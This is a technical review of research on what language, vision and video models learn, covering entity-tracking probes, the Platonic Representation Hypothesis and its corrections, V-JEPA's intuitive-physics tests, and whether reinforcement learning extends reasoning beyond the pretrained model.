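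Accuracy on this choice rose with every increase in the size of the Pythia models, from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. Guessing gives 50%. The model with 410 million parameters was already about as accurate as people. Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 participants, who averaged 79.3% when choosing between two answers and 75.3% when giving the location themselves. These averages leave out anyone who scored below 50% on a task. People did worse as the stories became more complicated, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, made almost no mistakes at any level of complexity.

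Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions and suitable responses, raised the OLMo 2 models' accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points when they had to state where an object was. It did not help when the test compared the probabilities of two continuations, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The base models had evidently learned to prefer the right location during pretraining, and instruction tuning mostly taught them to state it.

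When Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with made-up words or with unlikely ones such as "volcano" and "justice", accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. This shows that the models were not simply guessing from typical locations, such as keys being in drawers.

### Why the task format changes the verdict

A 410-million-parameter model can match people on the tidying stories, although GPT-3 failed the boxes task, because each story question is about a single object, and the last sentence that moves the object usually gives the answer. A model can find that sentence without keeping a record of the whole room. To list a box's contents, a model must account for everything that went in or out, and one missing object makes the answer wrong. None of the published story examples requires an inference like the one about the keys in the toolbox, where moving a container also moves its contents.

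Some of the choices are even easier. In one example, Dora puts a photo in a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer. A model could reject this just because the story never mentioned a drawer.

The comparison with people also favours the models, because participants had at most 40 seconds to read a story before the question appeared, while a transformer can look back at every word. Beating people under these conditions is therefore partly a matter of memory. Pythia and OLMo 2 had also seen code during pretraining, so we can't tell from their success whether text alone would have been enough.

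Even so, small base models show an ability on the stories that the boxes task does not detect. This ability is narrow, since Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on the false-belief stories described earlier.

### Which parts of a situation models keep

On the boxes task, CodeLlama-13B seems to gather the relevant information once it reaches the question, rather than updating a full record of the situation after every sentence. Tang and colleagues probed the model at the last word before its answer. One probe correctly identified which box each mentioned object was in less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. Another correctly identified whether an object was in the box that the question asked about nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also found no sign that the model worked through the operations in order, either from one operation to the next or from layer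 to layer.

Tang and colleagues found that when an object leaves a box, the model marks the object as removed without linking the mark to a particular box. This shortcut always gives the right answer in the original task, because every object occurs only once. They therefore wrote new texts in which the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often it made the model leave out an object that belonged in the answer.

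| Change to the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from Box 0 when the only hat is in Box 3, then ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Put a pill in each of two boxes, remove one, then ask about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach, put it in another box, then ask about that box | 62% | 1% |

The first test contains an instruction that nobody could carry out, so the second is fairer. In these two tests, erasing the mark from the activations brought back the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures, which is good evidence that the mark caused most of those failures. Erasing it helped less in the third test, where the model also has to account for the order of events. The larger model hardly ever failed that test, so at least some of these weaknesses shrink with size.

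Models may also have little need to represent a whole situation if their task depends on only part of it. Li, Cao and Cheung studied this in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* using state abstraction, an idea from reinforcement learning. An abstraction φ simplifies situations by treating some as the same. A general abstraction keeps what is needed to predict the future. It allows φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if every action has the same reward in s₁ and s₂ and the same chances of leading to each simplified situation. A much coarser abstraction requires only that the same action is best in both situations.

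In one test, a model has to move objects among containers until their arrangement matches a target. In one example, there are seven objects in five containers, and the player is standing at a basket that holds a creature and a letter. The general abstraction has to include the location of every object, while the coarsest needs only two facts: the letter is the next object to handle, and it is within reach.

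Fine-tuning raised the success rate of Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, on this task from 2.1% to 92.2%. Probes showed that models that did well tended to keep information about how to reach the goal and drop much of the information needed to predict the world in general. This held whether their success came from fine-tuning or from better pretraining. The pretrained models that failed kept neither kind of information well. Fine-tuning on a task can therefore produce a good representation of what to do next without a general model of the situation.

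The same distinction applies to Othello, where the set of legal moves reveals most of the board. A probe that recovers the board could therefore be finding only what the network needs to choose a legal move.

### Structures defined in the prompt

All the situations so far use familiar ideas, such as boxes and beakers, but a prompt can also define a structure that does not appear in any model's training data. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid and gave models a long random walk over it, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt does not describe the grid.

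As the walk continues, the activations for neighbouring words become more alike. One measure of this is the normalised Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ over neighbouring pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average of the activations for word i. Suppose three words lie in a row, A–B–C, and their activations are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. The neighbouring pairs contribute 1 + 1 = 2 and all pairs contribute 6, so E is 0.33. If B and C had each other's values, E would be 5/6, or 0.83. Lower energy means that the activations fit the layout better.

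Lepori and colleagues then tested whether four open models could use the layout. The prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked for the answer for a new word. The best accuracy on a 4×4 grid was about 40%. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so failure to understand the rule explains only part of the problem. The layout was also less clear in the activations for the example words than in those for the walk, as if the models had not fully carried it over to the new task.

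Models that reason at length before answering did better, but not reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, had some success when the words lay along a line but did very badly on grids. Gemini made almost no mistakes when given the coordinates.

Worked examples can help a model use the layout. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, examples of the rule and a correct answer. The words were in different places each time, so a model could not copy the layout from one demonstration to the next. Accuracy rose in all nine models tested. Demonstrations on a grid of a different shape also helped.

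The demonstrations did not improve the models' representation of the layout. In three Qwen3 base models, a linear probe identified which words were neighbours about equally well with and without demonstrations, and the energy hardly changed. Matsutani and colleagues then compared the damage from removing the directions the probe used with the damage from removing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt included demonstrations, so the models were relying more on the layout.

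Demonstrations don't change the weights, and these models had no post-training, so their ability to use a newly defined structure must have come from pretraining. That ability was limited, since they needed demonstrations in the prompt to use it. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from using the layout, because the models can also learn shortcuts from the demonstrations, such as ruling out words that the prompt has already used as answers.

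## What text and video teach about the physical world

The language models that tracked boxes and people learned about them mostly from written descriptions. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much different kinds of text help a model that later answers questions about images.

### What each kind of text contributes to vision

Han and colleagues pretrained language models on text alone and then gave each one the same short visual training. They attached a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors, and trained a small connecting network on 1 million captioned images. Then they fine-tuned the models on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of them with images. The models then took 16 tests in four groups:

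- general questions about what an image shows
- knowledge questions, such as science problems with diagrams
- reading text and charts
- "vision-centric" questions, such as counting objects or judging their positions in space

The first experiment trained models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on 0 to 100 billion tokens of web text. Scores generally rose with model size and the amount of text. Scores for reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of text. On vision-centric questions, the largest models kept improving with more text after the smaller ones had levelled off.

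Han and colleagues trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens of one kind of text, such as law, literature or code. The models that scored best on vision-centric questions, all above 42%, were trained either on text with a lot of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text with a lot of visual description, such as writing about art and food. Web text gave the best results on general questions and on reading text and charts, and no narrower source consistently improved these results.

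They also labelled passages by content and varied the share of each type while keeping the total at 30 billion tokens. Scores kept rising until reasoning made up about 75% of the text. A little visual description helped, but more of it added almost nothing. In a finer search over 30 mixtures, the one with 60% reasoning and 15% visual description had the best average score. The table shows part of that search.

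| Share of reasoning text | 5% visual description | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| 60% | 31.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 |
| 70% | 31.9 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| 80% | 31.5 | 32.4 | 32.2 |

All 30 scores lie within two points of each other, and every run used the same random seed, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning text builds a general ability to reason that carries over to images, while perception comes separately from broad text and depends more on the visual training. Reasoning text helped on the reasoning-heavy tests with all three vision encoders they tried, while the perception results varied by encoder. Removing perception examples from the visual training also hurt performance far more than removing reasoning examples.

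The ability that carries over is still weak in models of this size. When the models had to explain their answers, another language model judged 4.5% of the explanations to be sound if none of the pretraining text was code reasoning, and 9.5% if all of it was. Some of the benefit may not involve the images, since Han and colleagues also show that models can exploit language to answer visual questions.

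Finally, they trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One used the mixture that had worked best for language, with about 33% reasoning text. The other used a balanced mixture with about 52%, which had more code and much less literature.

| Tests | Language mixture | Balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|
| General | 46.92 | 49.59 |
| Knowledge | 28.35 | 29.02 |
| Text and charts | 21.49 | 23.63 |
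| Vision-centric | 46.31 | 46.59 |
| Overall | 37.32 | 38.64 |

In the larger runs, the balanced mixture performed better overall and also predicted text better. But the pattern of gains doesn't fit the two-part explanation. Scores rose by more than two points on the two groups that Han and colleagues consider mostly perception, and by only 0.3 points on vision-centric questions. These runs are therefore stronger evidence that the mixture works than that the explanation is correct.

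### Do models of text and images converge?

Han and colleagues see their results as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in a 2024 paper of the same name. The hypothesis is that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or from images. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and in this analogy text and images are two kinds of shadow.

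Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes a simple world of separate events, and a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. If the network learns this perfectly, the dot product of its vectors for two observations reflects how much more often than chance they occur together, as with Word2Vec's vectors for words. If every event also has exactly one image and one description, two images occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on images and one trained on text should arrange the events in the same way. Colours come close to meeting this condition. They computed one layout of colours from images and another from text, and both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

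Most things do not have exactly one image and one description. Huh and colleagues mention that words may not convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put into a picture.

To compare real networks, they used captioned images. An image model finds the k images most similar to each image, a language model finds the k captions most similar to its caption, and the score is the average share of neighbours that both models choose. Here is how it might work for five captioned photographs with k = 2:

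| Photograph | Neighbours by image | Neighbours by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus | blue bus, red apple | blue bus, train | 0.5 |
| Blue bus | red bus, train | red bus, train | 1 |
| Train | red bus, blue bus | red bus, blue bus | 1 |
| Red apple | green pear, red bus | green pear, red bus | 1 |
| Green pear | red apple, train | red apple, red bus | 0.5 |

The score is 0.8. Random choices would give k/(n − 1) on average for n photographs, which is 0.5 here.

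Huh and colleagues compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each of 1,024 Wikipedia images in language models and vision models. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the shared fraction reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

### Corrections for model size and number of images

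*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more similar than they are. Measures such as CKA, which Park used to compare city maps, give positive scores even for unrelated representations, and these scores rise with network width. Deeper models also have more chances of getting a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

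Their correction pairs the images with the wrong captions at random and repeats the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of these shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

s′ = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0].

The correction turns a raw score of 0.30 with τ = 0.20 into 0.125. Across 204 pairs of models, it lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore match vision models more closely in which items are near each other, but much less clearly in the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues call the weaker claim, that models converge on which items are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

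The number of images is a bigger problem for the nearest-neighbour score. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the closest match may be a different car in the same pose for an image model, and a caption about the same model of car for a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 images to 15 million. With k = 10 nearest neighbours, the agreement between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of image models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

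When k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection, agreement between image and language models did not fall. The original result used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement on broad groupings. That agreement remains after both corrections.

Captions leave out much of what an image shows, which could explain the disagreement over details. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement between language and image models, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. Agreement was then only 51% to 58% as high as between two image models, on a measure that ranks the distances between all pairs of items.

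They also found that recent language models no longer align better with vision as their scores on reasoning tests improve. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly restores the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.66 with alignment on detailed captions written by people, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with alignment. The paper also used 1,024 images and 10 neighbours, so its results again measure agreement on broad groupings.

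Factors other than size can also increase alignment. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a 109-million-parameter text model that reached an alignment score of 0.184, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 0.154. The smaller model was trained without next-token prediction and learned from text that accompanies images on the web, and either difference could explain its lead. Noise in individual captions can also affect such comparisons. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a tiny sentence encoder scored higher than every 7-billion-parameter language model tested, but it fell behind the Pythia models on one dataset after a correction for this noise.

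In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that scaling alone will never close the gap between vision and language representations. They show that no linear map fully aligns existing representations and trace this to the data. Partial alignment can still be useful, since Huh and colleagues cite a vision model that worked well with a language model when a single linear map connected them. But Gideoni and colleagues found that combined models made fewer errors when their vision and language parts were better aligned.

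### Predicting video without predicting pixels

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can learn basic physics from video without text. The model, V-JEPA, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts a representation of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels.

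During training, V-JEPA receives a video x with some blocks hidden. An encoder f turns x into a representation, and a predictor p uses this to estimate the representation of the hidden part y. Training minimises

‖p(f(x)) − f̄(y)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the estimate and the target. The target comes from f̄, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's own. This helps to stop the network from giving every video the same representation, which would make prediction trivial.

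*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a tree to explain the advantage of predicting in a learned representation instead of in pixels. A network that predicts pixels has to work out the position of every leaf, while a learned representation can ignore the leaves and keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object.

To test the trained network, Garrido and colleagues gave it the first frames of a video and had it predict the representations of the next frames. They call the distance between the predicted and actual representations "surprise". The test videos come in pairs that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and in one of the two videos it never reappears. The network is correct on a pair if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

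V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of paired videos in which one video is physically impossible, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, was only slightly better than networks with random weights. Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024 that accept video, were also only slightly better. The language models had to pick the impossible video, which is a different task from predicting what comes next. Newer models might do better.

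The next table gives results for a smaller V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos.

| Property | Test set | V-JEPA | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects continue to exist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects continue to exist when hidden | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
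| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Video pretraining gave no significant improvement over random weights for collisions, solidity (objects do not pass through each other) or objects keeping the same colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a network may need to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

V-JEPA needed surprisingly little video. The tutorials would take about 15 years to watch. When Garrido and colleagues cut them to 128 hours, repeated to keep the total amount of training the same, the model still scored more than 70% on every property they considered. The content of the videos mattered more than the amount. Training only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something, gave results close to chance, although that dataset contains 168 hours. A small amount of video therefore seems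 to be enough to learn some basic physics, as long as the video is varied.

### From a million hours of video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and has up to 1 billion parameters. In Assran and colleagues' tests on six image and video classification tasks, going from 2 million to 22 million videos and images raised its average accuracy by 1.0 point, a larger model added 1.5, and longer training added 0.8. The small gain from eleven times as much data fits Garrido and colleagues' result, though classifying actions does not test knowledge of physics.

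Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given the current frame and an action, the predictor predicts the representation of the next frame. To move an object, the system searches for actions whose predicted result is close to an image of the goal. With this method, robot arms in two laboratories could grasp, pick up and place new objects, with no training data from either laboratory.

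The model learned the effects of actions from the robot data, but its frozen representation of the scene came entirely from video. Learning that representation from the 62 hours of robot footage alone would probably have been much harder, but measuring how much the internet video contributed would require training the same system without it.

### Does a large error mean surprise?

A prediction error can be large for reasons unrelated to physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform, which is physically possible only if the platform is there, or kept falling, which is possible only through the opening.

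V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the opening and on the platform, so its ranking of the events was correct over the opening and incorrect on the platform. A single cut-off for separating possible from impossible videos was 80.7% accurate over the opening, 27.1% on the platform and 53.9% overall. It marked about 69% of the possible videos as impossible.

This suggests another explanation for some of the original V-JEPA's scores. A network that simply makes larger prediction errors when a falling object stops would do well on tests of support, where an object hangs in the air, and badly on tests of solidity, where an object passes through a surface. V-JEPA's results on GRASP follow that pattern. This would not explain its results when a ball disappears behind a screen, so the results on hidden objects are better evidence of physical knowledge.

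The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. For every model, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the best result for each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) uses one fixed setting and reports only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA on GRASP, compared with Garrido and colleagues' 66%. Further training on video raised the 50.7% score to 55.6%, and training that added physical measurements recorded over time raised it to 57.8%.

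Hristov and colleagues also fitted linear probes on IntPhys 2, a harder set with more complex scenes. The probes separated possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy for V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% for a pixel-predicting model. So V-JEPA 2's activations contain a little information about what is physically possible, but its prediction error does not reliably reflect it. The choice of layer may also matter. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), representations from V-JEPA 2's middle layers worked better than those from its last layers on the original surprise task.

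### Is text enough?

Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun now run companies that build world models. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Li contrasts language models, which learn the structure of text, with models that learn "the statistical structure of space and time". LeCun, who worked on V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, wants a model that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". According to Koepke and colleagues, LeCun and Jacob Browning argued in 2022 that language alone cannot give a model real understanding. Koepke and colleagues trace to Sutskever the opposing view that text may make other data redundant because the parts of the world that matter to people appear in language.

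Text clearly teaches models something about the physical world. Llama-2's activations contain a rough map of the world, and reasoning learned from text helps models answer questions about images. But the evidence suggests that text does not make images redundant. Language models and image models represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently, even when the captions are very long, and Han and colleagues found that perception depends heavily on visual training.

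Training on video does not guarantee that a model learns how the physical world works. VideoMAEv2 was trained on video but did little better than an untrained network, and V-JEPA did poorly on collisions. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) reports that V-JEPA achieved only limited results on IntPhys 2 when trained on SAYCam, a set of videos recorded from an infant's perspective. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues more broadly for the claim in its title.

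LeCun's definition depends on actions, which ordinary video does not record. V-JEPA 2 could plan only after training on robot data that included them. The taxi model learned only from tokens, but it can determine which intersection a turn leads to because its training data consisted of turns. A model can therefore learn the consequences of actions from symbols if the data record those actions in enough detail. Written text records chess moves and lines of code well, but it is a poor record of the movements and forces needed to pick up a cup.

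## Reinforcement learning: how far it depends on the pretrained model

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts instead of on existing text or video. The pretrained model makes the first attempts, and training can only reinforce what appears among them. Researchers disagree about how much this limits the model to what it learned in pretraining.

### Rewards for checkable answers

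Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual setup. The model reads a problem x and writes a solution y. A checker gives a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises

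J(θ) = average of r(x, y) over problems x and the solutions y that the model writes.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions to the same problem and scores each one against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training then makes solutions with positive scores more likely and solutions with negative scores less likely. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right ones score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

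Language models need pretraining before reinforcement learning because a network with random weights would practically never write a correct solution and get a reward. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, but Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves.

### Many attempts at one problem

A model that fails a problem once may still solve it sometimes. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

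pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, its pass@256 on that problem is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Its pass@8 is only about 8%, so a training run that samples eight solutions would usually have no correct solution to reward the first time it reaches this problem.

Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems, and the ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Model B scores higher with one attempt per problem, by 50% to 1%, but with 256 attempts model A's score rises to 92% while model B's stays at 50%.

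### More reliable, but not broader

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in models trained for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The table shows results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, training problems | Omni-MATH, held-out problems | MATH500 |
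|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model did much better than the base model, but with 256 attempts it did slightly worse on all three sets. In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

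With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because code has to pass every test.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has, much as fine-tuning strengthened an existing entity-tracking mechanism in Llama-7B. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, instead raised pass@k at every k, presumably because the stronger model's solutions contained reasoning that the weaker one rarely or never produced.

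*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and answered correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so they were not far beyond its reach. However, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau, which the paper counts as a modest gain in reasoning.

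Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence about these models on standard problems, which their pretraining probably covered well. The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, and they leave open whether much longer training could let a model solve problems its base model can't. A higher success rate on a single attempt is also useful, since a user who can't check answers can't pick the right one out of 256.

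### Longer training and new combinations

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers tested longer training by running a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 136,000 tasks for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Training normally penalises a model for moving too far from a fixed reference copy. The researchers periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one so that the model could keep changing. Pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

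These gains show that training can keep improving a model for a long time, but Yue and colleagues would also expect higher pass@1. The model had already been distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so it may have started with abilities that its original pretraining did not provide.

Controlled studies give stronger evidence of new abilities, because the researchers know which skills the model had beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model separate operations on strings and withheld their combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught it combinations it could not do before, and this ability extended to combinations it had not practised. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a related result for rules that rewrite symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model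 rarely solved even with far more attempts.

The ability to combine skills can also extend to larger problems than those seen in training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions with new structures, although some structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) used mathematics problems in which the answer to one part feeds into the next. Training on two-part problems instead of single ones raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%.

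Other experiments found little or no such transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% on separate mathematical skills after training but still failed most problems that needed two skills together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had models write programs that simulate moving objects. The models solved 60% to 70% of tasks with new combinations of features, such as gravity in a moving box, up from almost none, but solved almost no tasks that required a different kind of solution. The paper suggests that its combinations were easier than OMEGA's because a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

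*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests more specifically that models need to have seen skills combined before reinforcement learning. Models that had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning then learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning, while models that had learned the same skills only separately did not improve at all. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on combined tasks helps with the separate skills more than practice on separate skills helps with combined tasks. These results conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues unless the models in these studies already differed in some relevant way before reinforcement learning.

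### How much pretraining exposure is enough

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data. They generated arithmetic word problems, each with a specified number of operations and a setting such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of varying difficulty. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

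On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, improved pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on much easier or much harder problems was less effective. Zhang and colleagues call the range in between the model's "edge of competence".

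A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a new setting. During pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in a familiar setting, but any problems from the new one were the simplest kind, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings equally. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve longer problems in it. At 1%, which was still 100 million of 10 billion tokens, they learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. Pretraining therefore had to include enough simple examples from the new setting, but it did not have to include difficult ones.

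This is better evidence about pretraining than a comparison of finished language models, because Zhang and colleagues changed the pretraining data and kept the reinforcement learning the same. The 1% threshold may not apply to larger models or other tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Splitting a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning. They cite evidence that Qwen models respond better to reinforcement learning than Llama models because Qwen's mid-training included reasoning data. Some of what looks like the product of broad pretraining, including in Yue and colleagues' results, may therefore come from the narrower mid-training stage.

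### Whole solutions and component skills

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the conflicting results come from models in different starting states. Qu proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning begins:

- **Full-solution support** is how often the model can produce a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. Qu estimates it with pass@k at the largest affordable k.
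- **Primitive coverage** is how well the model performs each step when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the intermediate result. The score is the success rate on the weakest step, since one missing skill can block the whole solution.

If the pretrained model has the component skills and often produces whole solutions, reinforcement learning should mainly make those solutions more reliable, as Yue and colleagues found. If it has the skills but rarely produces whole solutions, training can teach it to combine them, provided some attempts succeed. If a skill is missing, the model probably needs further pretraining or demonstrations first.

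Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145. The problems required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small language models on different sets of examples and then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@64, in percent, on 150 held-out problems before and after reinforcement learning.

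| Examples before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3.3 / 37.6 | 2.0 / 24.2 | 9.3 / 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 / 0 | 0 / 50.0 | 0 / 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18.0 / 48.2 | 63.3 / 99.1 | 7.3 / 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89.3 / 100 | 98.7 / 99.8 | 53.3 / 97.1 |

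All three models that learned F and G separately could perform each operation almost perfectly, but two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning. Adding 100 examples that combined F and G was enough for reinforcement learning to work in all three. When support was already high, reinforcement learning mostly improved reliability. For Qwen3 with 300 combinations, pass@1 rose from 75.1% to 98.8%, while pass@64 rose by about 11 points.

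Gemma seems to be an exception, because it improved from 0% to 50% without seeing any combinations beforehand. Qu checked the training problems afterwards and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start learning. A pass@64 of zero on 150 test problems therefore doesn't show that the model will produce no correct answers to reward during training.

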